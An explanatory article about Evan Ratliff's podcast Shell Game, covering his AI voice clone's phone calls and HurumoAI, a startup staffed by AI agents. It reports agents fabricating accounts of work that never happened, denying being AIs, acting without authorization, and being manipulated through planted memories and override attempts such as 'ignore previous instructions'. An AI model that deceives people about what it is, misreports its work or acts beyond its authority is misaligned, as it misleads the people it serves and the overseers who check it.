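# Shell Game: Evan Ratliff's podcast about his AI voice clone and a startup run by AI agents

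## The show and how its AI characters were built

*Shell Game* is a narrative podcast in which the American journalist Evan Ratliff uses AI systems in his own life and reports what happens. In the first season, an AI with a synthetic copy of his voice makes and answers phone calls as him. In the second, he founds a startup, HurumoAI, whose other founders and first employees are AI programs with names, job titles and voices.

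Ratliff has covered technology for a couple of decades and often makes himself the test subject. In 2009 he tried to vanish for a month under a new identity, while *Wired* magazine offered $5,000 to readers who could find him, and they did. In 2010 he co-founded Atavist, which began as a magazine and grew into a publishing platform. He spent seven years as its chief executive, raised a couple of million dollars from well-known venture capital firms, and eventually sold the company at a bargain price. In Shell Game's *Minimum Viable Company* (2025), the opening episode of season two, he calls this the most stressful period of his life. The season grew out of a question he asks in that episode: "what if I could have the company without the responsibility?"

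Season one ran for six weekly episodes, from 9 July to 13 August 2024, ending with *The Future Isn't Real* (2024). Ratliff paid for it himself. Season two, which he made with the podcast companies Kaleidoscope and iHeart, ran for eight episodes from 12 November 2025 to 21 January 2026, and two bonus episodes followed in February. Most episodes last between half an hour and an hour.

The third season, a three-part miniseries, came out between 21 October and 4 November 2026. It covers AI-generated podcasts, part of the flood of cheaply made synthetic material that people call "AI slop". According to the episode summaries of Shell Game (2026), Ratliff built his own detector for such podcasts, found thousands of shows with AI hosts and listened to them in bulk. He then went looking for the people behind them. The *Shell Game* team also made a fully AI-generated show of its own to test whether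 a listener could find such a show meaningful, and had it ready to launch by the last episode.

### How a voice agent works

The first two seasons both depend on large language models, which are trained to predict text and can hold a conversation and follow instructions. ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A voice clone is a synthetic voice made from recordings of a real person, and it can speak any text. Ratliff first typed sentences for his clone to speak and played the results into friends' voicemail, but he got bored. He then connected the clone to a language model and a phone line so that it could hold a live call. In the trailer for Shell Game, he calls the result a voice agent.

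An AI agent is a language model given a goal, tools such as email or web search, and some freedom to act. In Scientific American's *What happens when you let AI agents run an entire start-up*, Ratliff gives the example of an agent that buys a plane ticket after the user supplies the destination, the dates and a credit card number. The season-one clone could talk about buying a ticket but had no way to buy one.

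In *Quality Assurance* (2024), the first episode of Shell Game, Ratliff explains how a call works. When a customer service representative picks up and asks how she can help, software turns her speech into text and sends it to a language model. The model already has a prompt, which is a set of written instructions describing its role and task. Under a typical prompt from that period, the model was Evan, calling a customer service number to resolve a problem of its own choosing. The model writes a reply, and a speech program reads it aloud in Ratliff's cloned voice. When the representative answers, the process repeats.

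The language model in that loop receives only text, without tone or any sign of who is speaking. This hardly matters with one person on the line, but it became a nuisance in season two, when Ratliff tried to hold three-way meetings with two AI colleagues. In Shell Game's *Outdoor Debugging* (2025), he recounts that they could not tell him from each other, and that he had to make everyone, himself included, start each remark with their name. Models that process speech directly existed by then, but they had been slow to reach the tools he was using.

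The loop also takes time. By Ratliff's figures, people in conversation leave 200 to 500 milliseconds between turns. A voice agent could take up to 3,000, long enough to reveal that it was an AI and to make the two sides talk over each other. With advice from hobbyists on YouTube and the chat service Discord, Ratliff cut his agent's delay to between 800 and 1,200 milliseconds. He could also turn on settings that added "um" and "uh" to the agent's speech and made it say "mm-hmm" while the other person was talking.

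Ratliff's first setup, at the start of 2024, was a messy combination of browser plugins and audio-routing software. After a couple of months he found Vapi, a platform for developers that connects transcription, a language model and speech generation. Once he attached a phone number, an agent could make and take calls unattended, several at a time, and Vapi gave him a recording and transcript of each one. Companies build these platforms with call centers in mind as customers, which explains much of how the agents later behaved.

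Ratliff made his voice clones with ElevenLabs, which offered two types. An instant clone cost $5 a month and needed a few minutes of audio. A professional clone cost $20 a month and needed at least half an hour of clean recording, which Ratliff had plenty of because he had hosted three podcasts. He uploaded a few hours of audio and had the finished voice a couple of hours later. The early calls in the first episode mostly use the instant clone, which he describes as a little wooden.

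Instant clones had improved a lot by February 2026. In Clearer Thinking's *What happens when your co-workers are AIs?* (2026), an interview with the podcast host Spencer Greenberg, Ratliff said that a minute or two of audio was now enough for a pretty good one, and that he had recently made one for somebody else, including a phone line, in about 15 minutes. For a professional clone, ElevenLabs has the person read out a phrase and matches it against the voice, while for an instant clone the user ticks a box to say that the person has consented.

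At first, Ratliff gave the clone only a first name and a task. For later calls, he wrote what Radiolab's *Shell Game* (2024) describes as a feature-length biography of himself, which the model could draw on while it talked. When it lacked a detail, the model made one up. Ratliff calls this confabulation, which means producing a plausible but false account where knowledge or memory is missing. He borrows the word from research on people with brain damage who cannot form certain memories. When asked what they had for breakfast, they may answer "eggs" because eggs are a typical breakfast food.

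### Which models Ratliff used

The sources disagree about which model the clone used in season one. Albergotti (2024) names GPT-4o, then OpenAI's latest model, in *Journalist Evan Ratliff's new podcast spotlights the deceptive power of AI voice clones*, an article for the news site Semafor. When Albergotti interviewed the clone, it said it ran on GPT-3, but this is very weak evidence because it also invented titles for the podcast's episodes in the same conversation. In the Clearer Thinking interview, however, Ratliff himself recalled the first test call to his wife and thought the model was "probably GPT-3".

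A recording from the early months is better evidence of the clone's model than anyone's memory. Partway through a customer service call, the clone reads out an error notice that it has reached the usage cap for GPT-4 and can continue with "the default model" or wait until later in the evening. So at least some early calls ran on GPT-4, and others may well have used an older model, which would fit Ratliff's memory. GPT-4o cannot have powered the whole season, because OpenAI only released it in May 2024 and he had been making calls since the start of the year. Vapi lets its users choose the model, so switching would have been easy. Semafor most likely named the model in use when the show came out.

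Season two also used a mix of tools and models. The awards entry for *Shell Game* lists Lindy, Retell AI and ElevenLabs among the tools behind the staff, but these are services around the language model, which in the early meetings was ChatGPT. By February 2026 Ratliff had moved most of the conversation to recent versions of Claude, which he found the best at playing employees. He kept an old, cheap Gemini model for small decisions, such as whether an email needed a reply. When he tried OpenAI's newest model on the phone, he found it "horrible" and didn't know why. His reports of what "the agents" could do therefore cover several models over about eight months.

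### Building the staff of HurumoAI

Ratliff built the first two characters in minutes in the summer of 2025, using Retell AI, a platform for call-center voice agents. He created Kyle Law, co-founder and later chief executive, by picking a ready-made voice from ElevenLabs and writing a short prompt. He then created Megan Flores, the other co-founder, the same way.

The agents could chat about a startup fairly convincingly, but they forgot everything when the call ended. A language model can only use the text it is given, and the platform cleared that text after each call, which is harmless in telemarketing. Ratliff and Megan had agreed on the name HurumoAI (*hurumo* means "impostor" in a fan dictionary of Tolkien's Elvish), but when he mentioned it on a later call, Megan called the company DataSync. He could fix this by pasting transcripts by hand into a file for each agent, but he soon had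 too many. The agents also promised him reports that they had no tools to write.

Maty Bohacek, whom Radiolab's *Shell Game* (2025) credits as the show's technical advisor, solved most of this. A few months after season one, he had emailed Ratliff unprompted, offering help with "anything AI or forensics related". Ratliff assumed he was a graduate student, but he was a Stanford undergraduate who had been doing AI research since high school in Prague, where he built a program that recognizes sign language and then talked his way into a deepfake-detection lab at Berkeley. Ratliff says Bohacek did most of the engineering at HurumoAI, then explained it to him until he could build and adjust agents himself.

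They used Lindy, a platform for building AI agents without writing code. They created an agent for each employee, connected it to its own email and Slack (group messaging) accounts, and gave it a trigger, an event that sets it to work. When an email arrives for Kyle, for example, the model first determines whether the message needs a response. If not, the process stops. Otherwise, the agent searches Kyle's memory for anything relevant, and can then search the web, create a spreadsheet or document, or check the calendar. Finally, it sends the reply and adds a summary of the exchange to the memory.

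Lindy handled only some of the work. Bohacek had to set up a separate service for the phone calls, on a server that ran around the clock. He also wrote a script for meetings, which Ratliff could start from his laptop with a topic, a list of attendees and a fixed number of turns. The script loaded each attendee's memory, made the agents speak one at a time, and added a summary to their memories afterwards. It also calculated the price, which was about 40 cents for a ten-minute meeting with four employees.

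Three more agents joined the two founders: Ash Roy as chief technology officer, Jennifer Nauro as head of human resources, and Tyler Talmadge as a junior sales associate, whom Ratliff suspects he added mainly for the southern accent. The agents differed less than their job titles suggest. Megan and Tyler ran on the same model at the same temperature, a setting that controls how predictable a model's output is. In the early weeks, they sometimes gave nearly the same answer to the same message. Ratliff says the two were almost identical until their memories filled up.

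The triggers mattered more than either man expected. They had half hoped to switch the agents on and find a finished company within a week. Instead the agents sat idle until something triggered them, so Ratliff added calendar alerts to start their work. A message from one agent also triggered the next, and without clear instructions about when to stop, a conversation could continue until the account ran out of credit.

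### Kyle Law's invented past

Each AI employee had a memory document, a Google Doc with a running log of its past that it consulted in later conversations. Kyle's has an entry for every event since Ratliff created the character in June 2025. Most of Kyle's biography, which Ratliff did not write, comes from this document.

Kyle's prompt said little. Ratliff describes it in one place as "a serial entrepreneur who loves to rise and grind" and in another as a startup guy who is thinking about co-founding a company. Ratliff then asked Kyle about his background over the phone, and Kyle said he had gone to Stanford and worked at two startups, one of them in financial technology. None of this was in the prompt, but the model continues text in a likely way, and a startup founder is very likely to have a Stanford degree.

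After the call, Kyle's claim that he went to Stanford was added to his memory document. The next time somebody asked, the model was given that document and repeated the claim, and the repetition was logged too. The setup Ratliff describes didn't separate what had happened to Kyle from what he had only said, so a guess from the first call was treated as fact from the second call on. Megan's claim to have spent eight years in the technology business was also made up on a call, ten minutes after Ratliff created her.

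Ratliff wrote Kyle's famous work ethic into the prompt himself. He came to regret it, because every time Kyle mentioned working through the weekend, the log gained another line about what a grinder he was. The loop amplified a trait from the prompt as readily as one the model had made up, and a listener can't tell which is which. When they discuss other people's AI experiments, Ratliff warns Greenberg that small changes in a prompt can produce large changes in behavior, and that without the full prompt nobody can tell how much of it is staged. The same caution applies to Kyle, because Ratliff only paraphrases Kyle's prompt.

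By early 2026 the document ran to about 300 pages, by Ratliff's estimate, though he had not checked in a while. That is probably too much for the model to take in at once, so the agent retrieves pieces of it, and neither he nor Bohacek could work out which pieces or in what order. Bohacek tried to give certain entries priority but found it difficult. Ratliff now thinks an organized database would have worked better than a chronological log. Strangers could also add false memories to the document. If someone wrote to Kyle as an old friend and mentioned a trip they had taken together, Kyle would usually reply warmly with further details of the trip, and the friendship then became part of the log. Relevant entries did not always affect Kyle's answers. Kyle occasionally denied being an AI, although that fact is in the document.

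## Season one: a cloned voice on the telephone

Ratliff started with customer service representatives, who have to talk to whoever calls. In early 2024 he had the clone call customer service lines, including that of the credit card company Discover, and let it choose what problem to raise. The companies announce that they record calls, and Ratliff recorded them too. He didn't tell the representatives that the caller was an AI.

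The clone was good at inventing problems but terrible at supporting them with convincing details. It gave one representative the account number 123456789 and, when told that no such account existed, corrected it to 987654321. Another representative pointed out that Discover's card numbers begin with 6011, unlike the one the clone had given. On a call about getting out of timeshares, it said it owned a paid-off timeshare at the Sunset Royal Beach Resort in Cancun. Sometimes it started talking as if it were the representative, so Ratliff added an instruction not to.

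No representative in the first episode of Shell Game accuses the caller of being a machine, but Ratliff doubts that "fooled" is the right word. He argues that people trust a voice on the phone by default, and that they treated the clone as real, whatever they privately believed, as long as it didn't clearly violate their expectations. After dozens of calls, making them started to feel "a little bit mean", and he looked for people whose time he didn't mind wasting.

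### Telemarketers and scammers

Ratliff got a new phone number and spread it around by requesting insurance quotes, entering free raffles, and having the clone call numbers he had found online for common scams. In Shell Game's *Me and My Scammer* (2024), he says the calls started within a week. He prompted the clone to be chatty and interested in whatever the caller was offering.

The same prompt could lead the clone to behave in opposite ways. A man claiming to represent Publishers Clearing House, a sweepstakes company, offered the clone $5.5 million, a Mercedes and $25,000 a month for life. The clone suggested finding the person who had actually won. When the same group called again, the clone said it had pen and paper ready to take down the details.

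A home warranty salesman noted the spelling of the clone's surname and showed no sign of doubt. A health insurance seller who gave her name as Brittany told the clone it was a robot. Ratliff had instructed it not to admit to being an AI, but it described itself as a "human like voice AI agent" and then confirmed that it was an AI.

Some of the callers were AIs too. One, which was selling health insurance, gave its name as "Steve Wilson" and moments later as "Steve Brown". Ratliff recognized the office chatter in the background as a loop of about 20 seconds, a feature that several calling platforms offer. Steve asked about the clone's income and then offered to transfer the call to the "benefits department".

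### Two copies of the clone

Ratliff then had one clone call another. He told each clone that it was Evan Ratliff having a friendly conversation and gave it the names of some family members. In Shell Game's *Conversations With Myself* (2024), they reminisce about a barbecue that never happened and agree to meet at a park at 11 a.m. to take photographs. They then say goodbye for five minutes because Ratliff hadn't given either a way to hang up.

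In another of these calls, one clone asks whether the other has a family. The second says it is married to Sam and has two children, names them, and asks the same question back. The first replies that it is also married to Sam and has two children with the same names, and neither clone remarks on the coincidence. The first adds that its children keep it on its toes, just as the other clone's daughter does, and mentions her by name.

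The models received only text, so they couldn't detect that the voices matched. But the names were in the text, and in a friendly reply the first clone mentioned the other's daughter by name and claimed to have a daughter with the same name. After "how about you?", the most likely reply is a description of one's own family, in much the same form as the one just given. A person would also have some idea of who was on the line, and two separate families with identical names wouldn't fit that idea. Nothing in the clones' replies suggests that they made a similar check.

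Ratliff prompted one clone to ask the other whether it had noticed anything strange, and the other blamed the call quality. When he had one ask outright whether the other had stolen its identity, the other denied it and asked if the caller was okay. The accuser apologized, and they went back to small talk. When he told the clones they were in a dispute, they made up almost immediately unless he forbade it. Raising the temperature setting from 0.1 to its maximum of 2 produced gibberish, so he settled on roughly 0.5.

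In the interview with Clearer Thinking, Ratliff says that even a child would have remarked on the matching names. That's true, but the agent, unlike a child, had been prompted to have a friendly chat in character, and pointing out an impossible coincidence would have spoiled the scene. The same model might well have spotted the problem if he had shown it the transcript and asked what was odd. The call is good evidence that an agent can talk fluently without keeping track of whom it is talking to, but weak evidence about what the model could work out.

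### The therapist

The next trial needed a clone that knew more about Ratliff, so he wrote it a biography of about 8,000 words that covered his mental health, failed relationships and private hopes. In Shell Game's *Take a Deep Breath* (2024), he admits that he uploaded all this to a startup he knew almost nothing about.

Ratliff first had the clone talk to AI therapists. Researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago had tested one, Lumen, on more than 60 patients and reported improvements in depression and anxiety. With the clone, Lumen mostly repeated "Sorry, that is beyond me." Another, Claire, asked the clone to imagine putting its fear of a book failing into a balloon and letting it float away. The clone said it felt lighter. Many of the worries it described were Ratliff's real ones, including his father's cancer diagnosis, but it presented some fears from years earlier as current.

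Ratliff then booked a human therapist, whom he calls Rebecca, through the online service BetterHelp for about $90 a session. He didn't tell her she would be talking to an AI. The first session failed because the clone couldn't get through the phone menu, so he listened to the second on mute in case it needed help. The clone told Rebecca it was torn between ambition and enjoying life. When she asked about earlier diagnoses, it mentioned mild depression and anxiety, and said a previous professional had noticed a tendency towards perfectionism.

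The biography didn't contain the word "perfectionism". Ratliff thought the model had made a bit of a leap from what he had written about work, though he could relate it to his own experience. The clone invented the professional's remark. Rebecca's attentive questions seemed to make this worse, because the clone answered them with deeper problems that Ratliff didn't think he had. He wondered whether it was inferring them from hints in the biography. The simpler explanation is that a therapist asks about problems, and the clone supplied them as readily as it had supplied account numbers.

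Ratliff came to the third session himself, on video, and apologized. As he tells it on Radiolab, Rebecca noticed nothing badly wrong in the first half of the clone's session. Then the delays and strange delivery made her suspect that an anxious client was typing answers for a bot to read aloud. She carried on because she didn't want to scare him away from therapy. She was unnerved but not angry, and she didn't want him to record their conversation.

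### Work calls

Ratliff gave the clone specific errands for work. It asked Seyward Darby, a former colleague, to run the trailer for *Shell Game* in her podcast's feed, and she agreed. Moments later she asked what "weird recording" she was hearing, called it mildly terrifying and hung up. Mangesh Hattikudur, who runs Kaleidoscope, laughed from the start but still discussed the podcast with it. In Shell Game's *My Digital Twin* (2024), the clone joins a conference call, says it is only there to listen, and keeps interrupting to repeat this.

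The clone's most useful call was to Chris Giovinazzo, an old friend of Ratliff's and a partner at an Atlanta law firm, who already knew about the clone from an earlier call. In February 2024 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone calls in the US, had declared robocalls with AI voices illegal, and Ratliff wanted to know whether his own calls counted. Giovinazzo thought they were probably legal because Ratliff wasn't selling anything, but warned that the law, as he remembered it, made no exception for people who broke it unknowingly. Ratliff, who ate lunch and read a book while the clone talked, judged the discussion about as good as the one he would have had himself.

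The clone could also conduct an interview. Ratliff gave it his usual mix of questions and notes, and it talked for 15 minutes with Nikhil Gupta, chief executive of Vapi, the company whose platform ran the clone. Gupta recognized it quickly, perhaps because Ratliff had left Vapi's fake office noise on. The clone asked about most of the right topics but missed obvious follow-up questions. Gupta told it that the pace of change was "mostly scary", and Ratliff wondered whether people open up more to a machine. This is hard to judge from one interview, especially as Gupta said much the same thing when Ratliff called him right afterwards. Only some of the other people the clone interviewed realized it was an AI.

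The clone did worse when it had to answer questions on Ratliff's behalf. Albergotti recognized it from its delays, but it insisted that it was the real Evan. He told it to disregard its previous instructions and later asked for the US presidents in alphabetical order, which it recited in about ten seconds. It also made up episode titles for him, and one of them, "The Future Isn't Real", became the title of the finale.

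Ratliff estimates that correcting the clone's mistakes, apologizing to people and asking permission to use the recordings took up close to 90 percent of the time it saved him.

### Friends and family

Ratliff's wife was one of the first people he tested the clone on. She knew he was cloning his voice but not when the clone would call, and she started laughing as soon as she heard it. Most of his friends had no warning. The clone called them from his own number or answered when they called him.

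In the finale of Shell Game, people reacted to Ratliff's voice clone in very different ways. Warren, a soccer fan, noticed that "Evan" was speaking in short chunks, guessed that it was an AI and was delighted. Ali swore at it. John, a writer, said he felt lonely, while the clone denied being an AI and blamed the connection. Keegan worked it out while on a run, but when Ratliff himself called afterwards, Keegan was only about 90 percent sure he was talking to the real Ratliff. He still had doubts at least a month later.

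The worst call, in June 2024, was between the clone and a friend of Ratliff's who had ended up in the same hotel as the US men's soccer team and had excitedly texted Ratliff about it. The friend took the clone's gushing replies for sarcasm. Then the clone asked what he had wanted to share, although he had already told it, and proposed plans for Thursday but said it would arrive on Friday. The friend wondered whether Ratliff had been kidnapped or was on drugs, then feared he was having a mental breakdown. Mistakes like these revealed the AI to other people, but to him they sounded like symptoms. When he asked if he could help, the clone replied, "Just having you listen helps a lot". Ratliff felt guilty about the call but continued the experiment.

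Ratliff's daughters knew they were talking to a clone, and the six-year-old had been asking for a turn for weeks. When the clone suggested propping the phone up at dinner so it could join in, she said her parents didn't allow phones at the table. Ratliff's father, who was days away from major surgery, didn't know he was talking to a clone. When it asked how he had been since his trip to the hospital, he began to answer. Ratliff couldn't bear to listen, so he stopped the clone and took over. After recovering, his father asked for a clone of his own to teach people about logistics, and Ratliff helped him make one.

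### The objection about consent

In FARSIGHT's *is anyone there?*, Ratliff says he thinks most strangers believed they were talking to a human, though an odd one. Listeners can't confirm this from the recordings, because a representative who suspects a machine may have to stay as polite as one who doesn't. Most people who knew him sensed something was wrong, even if they couldn't immediately say what.

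The interviewer told Ratliff that some reviewers found it mean-spirited to trick minimum-wage workers into thinking they were talking to a real person. Ratliff accepted the criticism but said he didn't feel bad. He said a call center worker had put up with a difficult customer for two minutes, probably on a day when real people were screaming at them, and nobody was harmed. He added that he mostly hears the complaint from people who stopped listening after the first episode.

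This is a reasonable answer about harm in the call centers, but it doesn't address consent. The harder cases are in the later episodes, where a therapist worked under a false impression and a friend was frightened for Ratliff. He got his friends' permission to use the recordings only after the calls, when they could no longer refuse to take part. He acknowledges that reporters are normally supposed to identify themselves and that he chose to deceive people for the story, as he did when he tried to vanish in 2009.

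### Scam calls and bank checks by 2026

Ratliff kept the scam line running after the season ended, and at the time of the FARSIGHT interview it was getting 30 or 40 calls a day. In February 2026 he told Clearer Thinking that an AI now often starts the call and then hands it to a human. Steve had worked the same way in 2024. This lets a scam operation make far more calls without hiring more people, and saves its human callers for those who stay on the line.

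In scams that use a relative's cloned voice, the "grandchild" also often hands off the call, saying they have been arrested and can only talk for a few seconds before a "lawyer" comes on to ask for bail money. In 2024 Ratliff suspected that some reported cases were strangers pretending to be a grandchild without cloning a voice. His wife's grandmother tests such callers by asking if they are her grandson Fred, who doesn't exist. By 2026 he had no doubt that scammers were using cloned voices, but he said hardly anyone was counting the cases.

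By 2026, cloning a voice and connecting it to a phone line took 15 minutes, and many AI phone companies had built cloning into their products. Some cloning apps had no controls on whose voice a customer could copy.

Some time after the season, Ratliff found that his clone could pass the voice check on his own bank account. He named Chase as an example of a bank that uses voice ID but didn't clearly say it was his bank. This is one person's report about one bank, so it doesn't show how often such checks fail. Greenberg, the interviewer, concluded that voice ID was "basically dead". Ratliff called it at least an arms race, in which banks are probably using AI to detect fake voices while scammers use it to make them.

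## Season two: HurumoAI, a startup staffed by AI agents

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has forecast a billion-dollar company with only one human in it. The awards entry for *Shell Game* presents season two as a test of that forecast. Investors call a startup worth that much a unicorn. In Masters of Scale's *Can an AI agent be your CEO?*, Ratliff says the idea of a "one person unicorn" made him wonder what he could use agents for. He also wanted to know what running such a company would feel like and why anybody would want one.

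HurumoAI had five agents. Kyle was chief executive, Megan ran sales and marketing, Ash ran technology and product, Jennifer ran human resources, and Tyler worked in sales, although the company had nothing to sell yet. Ratliff planned to be a mostly silent third co-founder. The company never quite met Altman's terms because it also depended on Bohacek's engineering, and Ratliff admits that it had become a two-human startup.

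### Sloth Surf

The agents' first joint project was to write a prompt for an image generator to draw a logo. Their early ideas were banal, so Ratliff raised the temperature setting from 0.85 to 1.5, which produced nonsense, and then settled on about 1.1. After a dozen meetings, in which the agents used up many of their turns complimenting each other, they agreed on a chameleon inside a human brain made partly of circuits. Ratliff liked the result.

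They eventually built a product and named it Sloth Surf. A user who is about to procrastinate goes to the site and enters what they were going to do, such as watch YouTube videos. An agent browses in their place and emails them a summary, and the user goes back to work. The summary links to the videos, so the user can still watch them all, which Ratliff admits is a flaw.

Ratliff told Clearer Thinking that he wrote none of the app and that the agents created all of it. But in Shell Game's *Welcome Aboard* (2026), he says they got a working prototype running with Bohacek's help. Both can be true, but Bohacek's help makes the app weaker evidence of what the agents could have built with only an amateur in charge.

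HurumoAI released a public test version in early November 2025. It had a couple of hundred users at first and 2,000 by the middle of the month, according to Shell Game's *Launch* (2026). By February, Ratliff was saying it had thousands. The season's first episode came out on 12 November, and he credits the podcast with raising the company's profile. Many of the new users were probably listeners who wanted to see what the agents had made. The app was free and the company had no revenue.

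### Pitching to investors

Kyle was best at bulk work. Ratliff could ask him to pitch investors who had backed AI companies, and Kyle would find the names, fill in a spreadsheet and send each investor a tailored email, all in about 15 minutes. Some emails bounced because Kyle had the wrong address, but a human assistant would have made some of those mistakes too.

Kyle pitched HurumoAI to more than 100 investors. One asked where Kyle had found his address so he could have it removed. Another backed only companies with a cryptocurrency component, and a third wanted to see revenue. An investor who had turned down Ratliff's previous startup 15 years earlier asked for the slides, which the agents had made, and turned down HurumoAI too.

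The video calls went worse. Ratliff had given Kyle a video avatar, and Kyle booked a 15-minute call with an investor who had funded AI applications. When the investor asked if the founder was on the call, Kyle replied that the image was completely black. The workaround that put the avatar on Zoom had left the agent with a blank screen. The investor said he found it disrespectful to meet an AI and left. A second investor, who had approached HurumoAI herself, asked whether Kyle was an AI. Kyle said "Absolutely" and explained why this made the company special. She laughed and hung up.

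Flo Crivello, chief executive of Lindy, which sold technology used to run Kyle, emailed Kyle for feedback because he was the contact on one of Lindy's biggest accounts, which cost nearly $1,000 a month. When Kyle's avatar appeared on the call, Crivello swore, carried his laptop around the office to show his colleagues, and hung up. He later told Ratliff that he had taken Kyle for a generic bot with no insights to offer. HurumoAI had still raised no money when Ratliff spoke to Scientific American, almost a year after he founded it.

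### Work that never happened

The agents also reported work they hadn't done. One might phone Ratliff unprompted and give an entirely false account of its day. One agent said the company had done user testing and had 200 users, when no testing had taken place. Kyle's claim to a Stanford degree was the same kind of confabulation. The false reports also went into the memory documents, and Ratliff had to go through hundreds of pages from time to time to remove them.

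Ratliff told Scientific American that about 10 percent of what the agents told him was "completely made-up". Nobody measured the share, and it may well have been higher than his impression, since he could only count the fabrications he noticed. Even at 10 percent, somebody has to check every report, because the false ones sound just like the true ones. Ratliff says he yelled at the agents several times in six months, though he had hardly yelled at another adult in years.

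It is therefore hard to say how much time the agents saved. Lindy sent Ratliff weekly estimates, one of which credited them with saving 21 hours and 40 minutes across 326 tasks, but he found the method debatable. He said the agents were quick at research and lists, but that giving them tasks that required continuing thought or learning took him longer than doing the work himself. They cost much less than human staff but also did less work.

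### The hiking exchange

The agents did nothing until triggered, but were then hard to stop. One Monday in June 2025, Ratliff asked in the company's social Slack channel what everyone had done at the weekend. Tyler claimed to have hiked on Mount Tamalpais and Ash at Point Reyes, both near San Francisco, although Ratliff had never told them that the company was in California. Kyle claimed to have worked all weekend and proposed "outdoor debugging sessions". Ratliff joked that this sounded like an offsite, or company retreat, in the making.

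The agents treated the joke as a task. They discussed routes, difficulty levels and holding code reviews at scenic overlooks. Hoping to put their enthusiasm to use, Ratliff asked Kyle for a spreadsheet of options, which Kyle promised but had no tool to make. Ratliff then logged off to work. When he came back two hours later, the agents had exchanged more than 150 messages.

Ratliff told the agents to stop, but according to Shell Game, each request set off another round of replies. The exchange ended only when it had used up the $30 of credit in the Lindy account.

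This happened mostly because the agents had no instruction to stop. They also answered spam, and sometimes their own posts. Ratliff later told them to weigh in only once or twice on a topic, which helped. When he brought up hiking again at the end of the season, they recommended a trail and stopped. He and Bohacek walked it in January 2026, and it took them four hours instead of the two the agents had estimated.

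### Requests from outsiders

The agents were just as willing to act on requests from outside the company. If someone emailed a product suggestion and an agent had the tools to carry it out, the agent would do so without considering whether the idea was good. The agents would also give away confidential information unless their prompts forbade it. Greenberg suggested that they were still behaving like helpful assistants despite their assigned roles, and Ratliff agreed.

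After the show made the agents famous, hundreds of people wrote to them. In Shell Game's *Kyle vs. the World* (2026), Kyle answered a marketing email from a company that sells investor leads, arranged a video call and praised the product. Kyle also signed up for online lectures, found the link and the access code, and joined without help. At one lecture, on "the AI social agent revolution", Kyle kept talking to a host who had muted the audience. Ratliff only found out from the call logs. This was about as independent as the agents ever got, and it didn't help the company.

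Kyle still fell for strangers posing as old friends, and reminisced with one about a shopping cart prank, marveling that they hadn't been arrested. Kyle answered a message from "Mom" by promising to call soon and writing "Love you".

Other tricks failed. Kyle turned away people who told it to ignore its previous instructions. Mat Honan, editor in chief of *MIT Technology Review* and an old friend of Ratliff's, offered to buy the company and asked Kyle to keep some information from Ratliff. Kyle refused and reported the offer to Ratliff. Honan also sent Megan a fake trademark complaint on behalf of "Costa Rica Sloth Surfing Experiences, Inc." Megan alerted Kyle, who drew up a sensible plan that began with calling a lawyer that day, but never made the call.

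The agents were easy to befriend but hard to turn against their co-founder. By then Ratliff had spent months adding warnings to their prompts, so it's unclear how much of this loyalty came from the models. Honan had set ChatGPT's browser agent to pester HurumoAI without realizing it had access to his email. It drafted a message to Megan but asked him before sending it.

### Megan's reluctance to replace Kyle

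Kyle had flaws as a chief executive, including a habit of talking over people, and at one point Ratliff decided to give Megan the job. He expected the usual flattery and instant agreement, but Megan said she didn't want to go behind Kyle's back and wasn't sure she was ready. She often cut these calls short, claiming to have another meeting. Other agents did the same when he asked why they were performing badly.

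Ratliff suspects that the training data contains many examples of people escaping awkward conversations, and he doubts that anyone could tell whether Megan's discomfort was felt or performed. Her reluctance may simply have come from her role and memory document, which made her Kyle's co-founder. A co-founder would plausibly hesitate on hearing of a plan to remove a colleague. The phone system let agents hang up, so the model only had to supply an excuse. Kyle stayed on as chief executive.

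The agents could also react to the same news in opposite ways. On the day the first episode came out, Ratliff confessed that he had been recording everything for *Shell Game*. Megan said he had been operating with "a completely different agenda", and he felt guilty, while Kyle congratulated him on the launch. In the finale, Ratliff has his voice clone call Kyle and take over Ratliff's role as co-founder, which leaves HurumoAI, at least as a joke, with no humans.

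### Julia

In the autumn of 2025 HurumoAI hired a human, Julia, as a social media and marketing intern. The job was 20 hours a week on a one-month contract and paid the top of the advertised range. It drew more than 300 applications, according to the podcast analysis site StationLM's automated summary of an interview with Ratliff. Kyle phoned a candidate called Sandra without authorization, according to another StationLM summary.

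Jennifer interviewed the candidates as a video avatar. Ratliff says that everyone who applied knew they would be dealing with AI agents and that he wasn't trying to fool anybody. In an interview for the agents' own podcast about their startup, Julia later told Kyle that she was "shocked" when her camera came on and the interviewer was an AI. She may have known about the agents without expecting one to interview her. She did know about them before she accepted the job. Her contract said that the company recorded its meetings and calls for a podcast, but she didn't know that Ratliff existed.

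Julia's first call with Megan, her supervisor, went well for 15 minutes, until Megan hung up too early. Julia called back immediately. Megan's memory hadn't yet updated, and she asked whether Julia had any thoughts about social media, which they had just spent the call discussing.

Over the next two weeks Julia said more than once that she had sent in her work, but Ratliff could find none of it. She missed two scheduled calls and mentioned an emergency with her pet. Megan followed up only because Ratliff told her to. He suspected that Julia had noticed how forgetful the agents were and was taking advantage of it, which he rather admired. He and Megan agreed to fire her, and Megan did so by voicemail.

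Ratliff forgot to close Julia's Slack account. Two weeks later, Megan messaged her there about a meeting the next day and a holiday that had already passed. Julia replied that Megan had fired her, and Megan denied it until Julia sent a screenshot of the voicemail. Julia also said she hadn't been paid, though Ratliff's records showed that she had. He switched off Megan's automatic replies, told her roughly what to say for the rest of the conversation, and had her offer Julia three more weeks. Megan then told Jennifer, the head of human resources, about the rehiring, but Jennifer had never heard about the firing. Megan also falsely said that Julia had shown her some good work.

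The second attempt began better. Julia told Ash that the app felt "a little gimmicky" and that she didn't see why anyone would open it instead of TikTok. She suggested presenting it as a mental health aid and asked for a full-time job. Ratliff discovered that some of his emails to her had been going to an address that didn't exist. This makes her complaint that she lacked materials more believable, though it doesn't explain the work he never received.

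One evening Julia finally emailed a social media plan and asked on Slack whether it had arrived. Megan repeatedly replied that it hadn't, although it was in her inbox. Jennifer sent a stream of near-identical greetings. When Julia complained to the whole company that bots were flooding her with messages, Tyler answered, "I'm not a bot," and said he was "a real person". Megan also denied being a bot. The exchange lasted 11 minutes. No one had asked the agents to lie about this, and the lie probably didn't fool Julia, who already knew what they were.

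The plan was about 400 words long, and Ratliff suspected that a chatbot had written it. Julia then backed out of making the TikTok videos the plan proposed. When she complained that one of Megan's emails was passive-aggressive, Ratliff recognized it as one he had prompted. Megan, speaking without his guidance, apologized at once. In over a month of paid work, Julia produced the plan and two LinkedIn posts. She stopped replying when her contract ended and didn't answer Ratliff when he wrote to her about the show.

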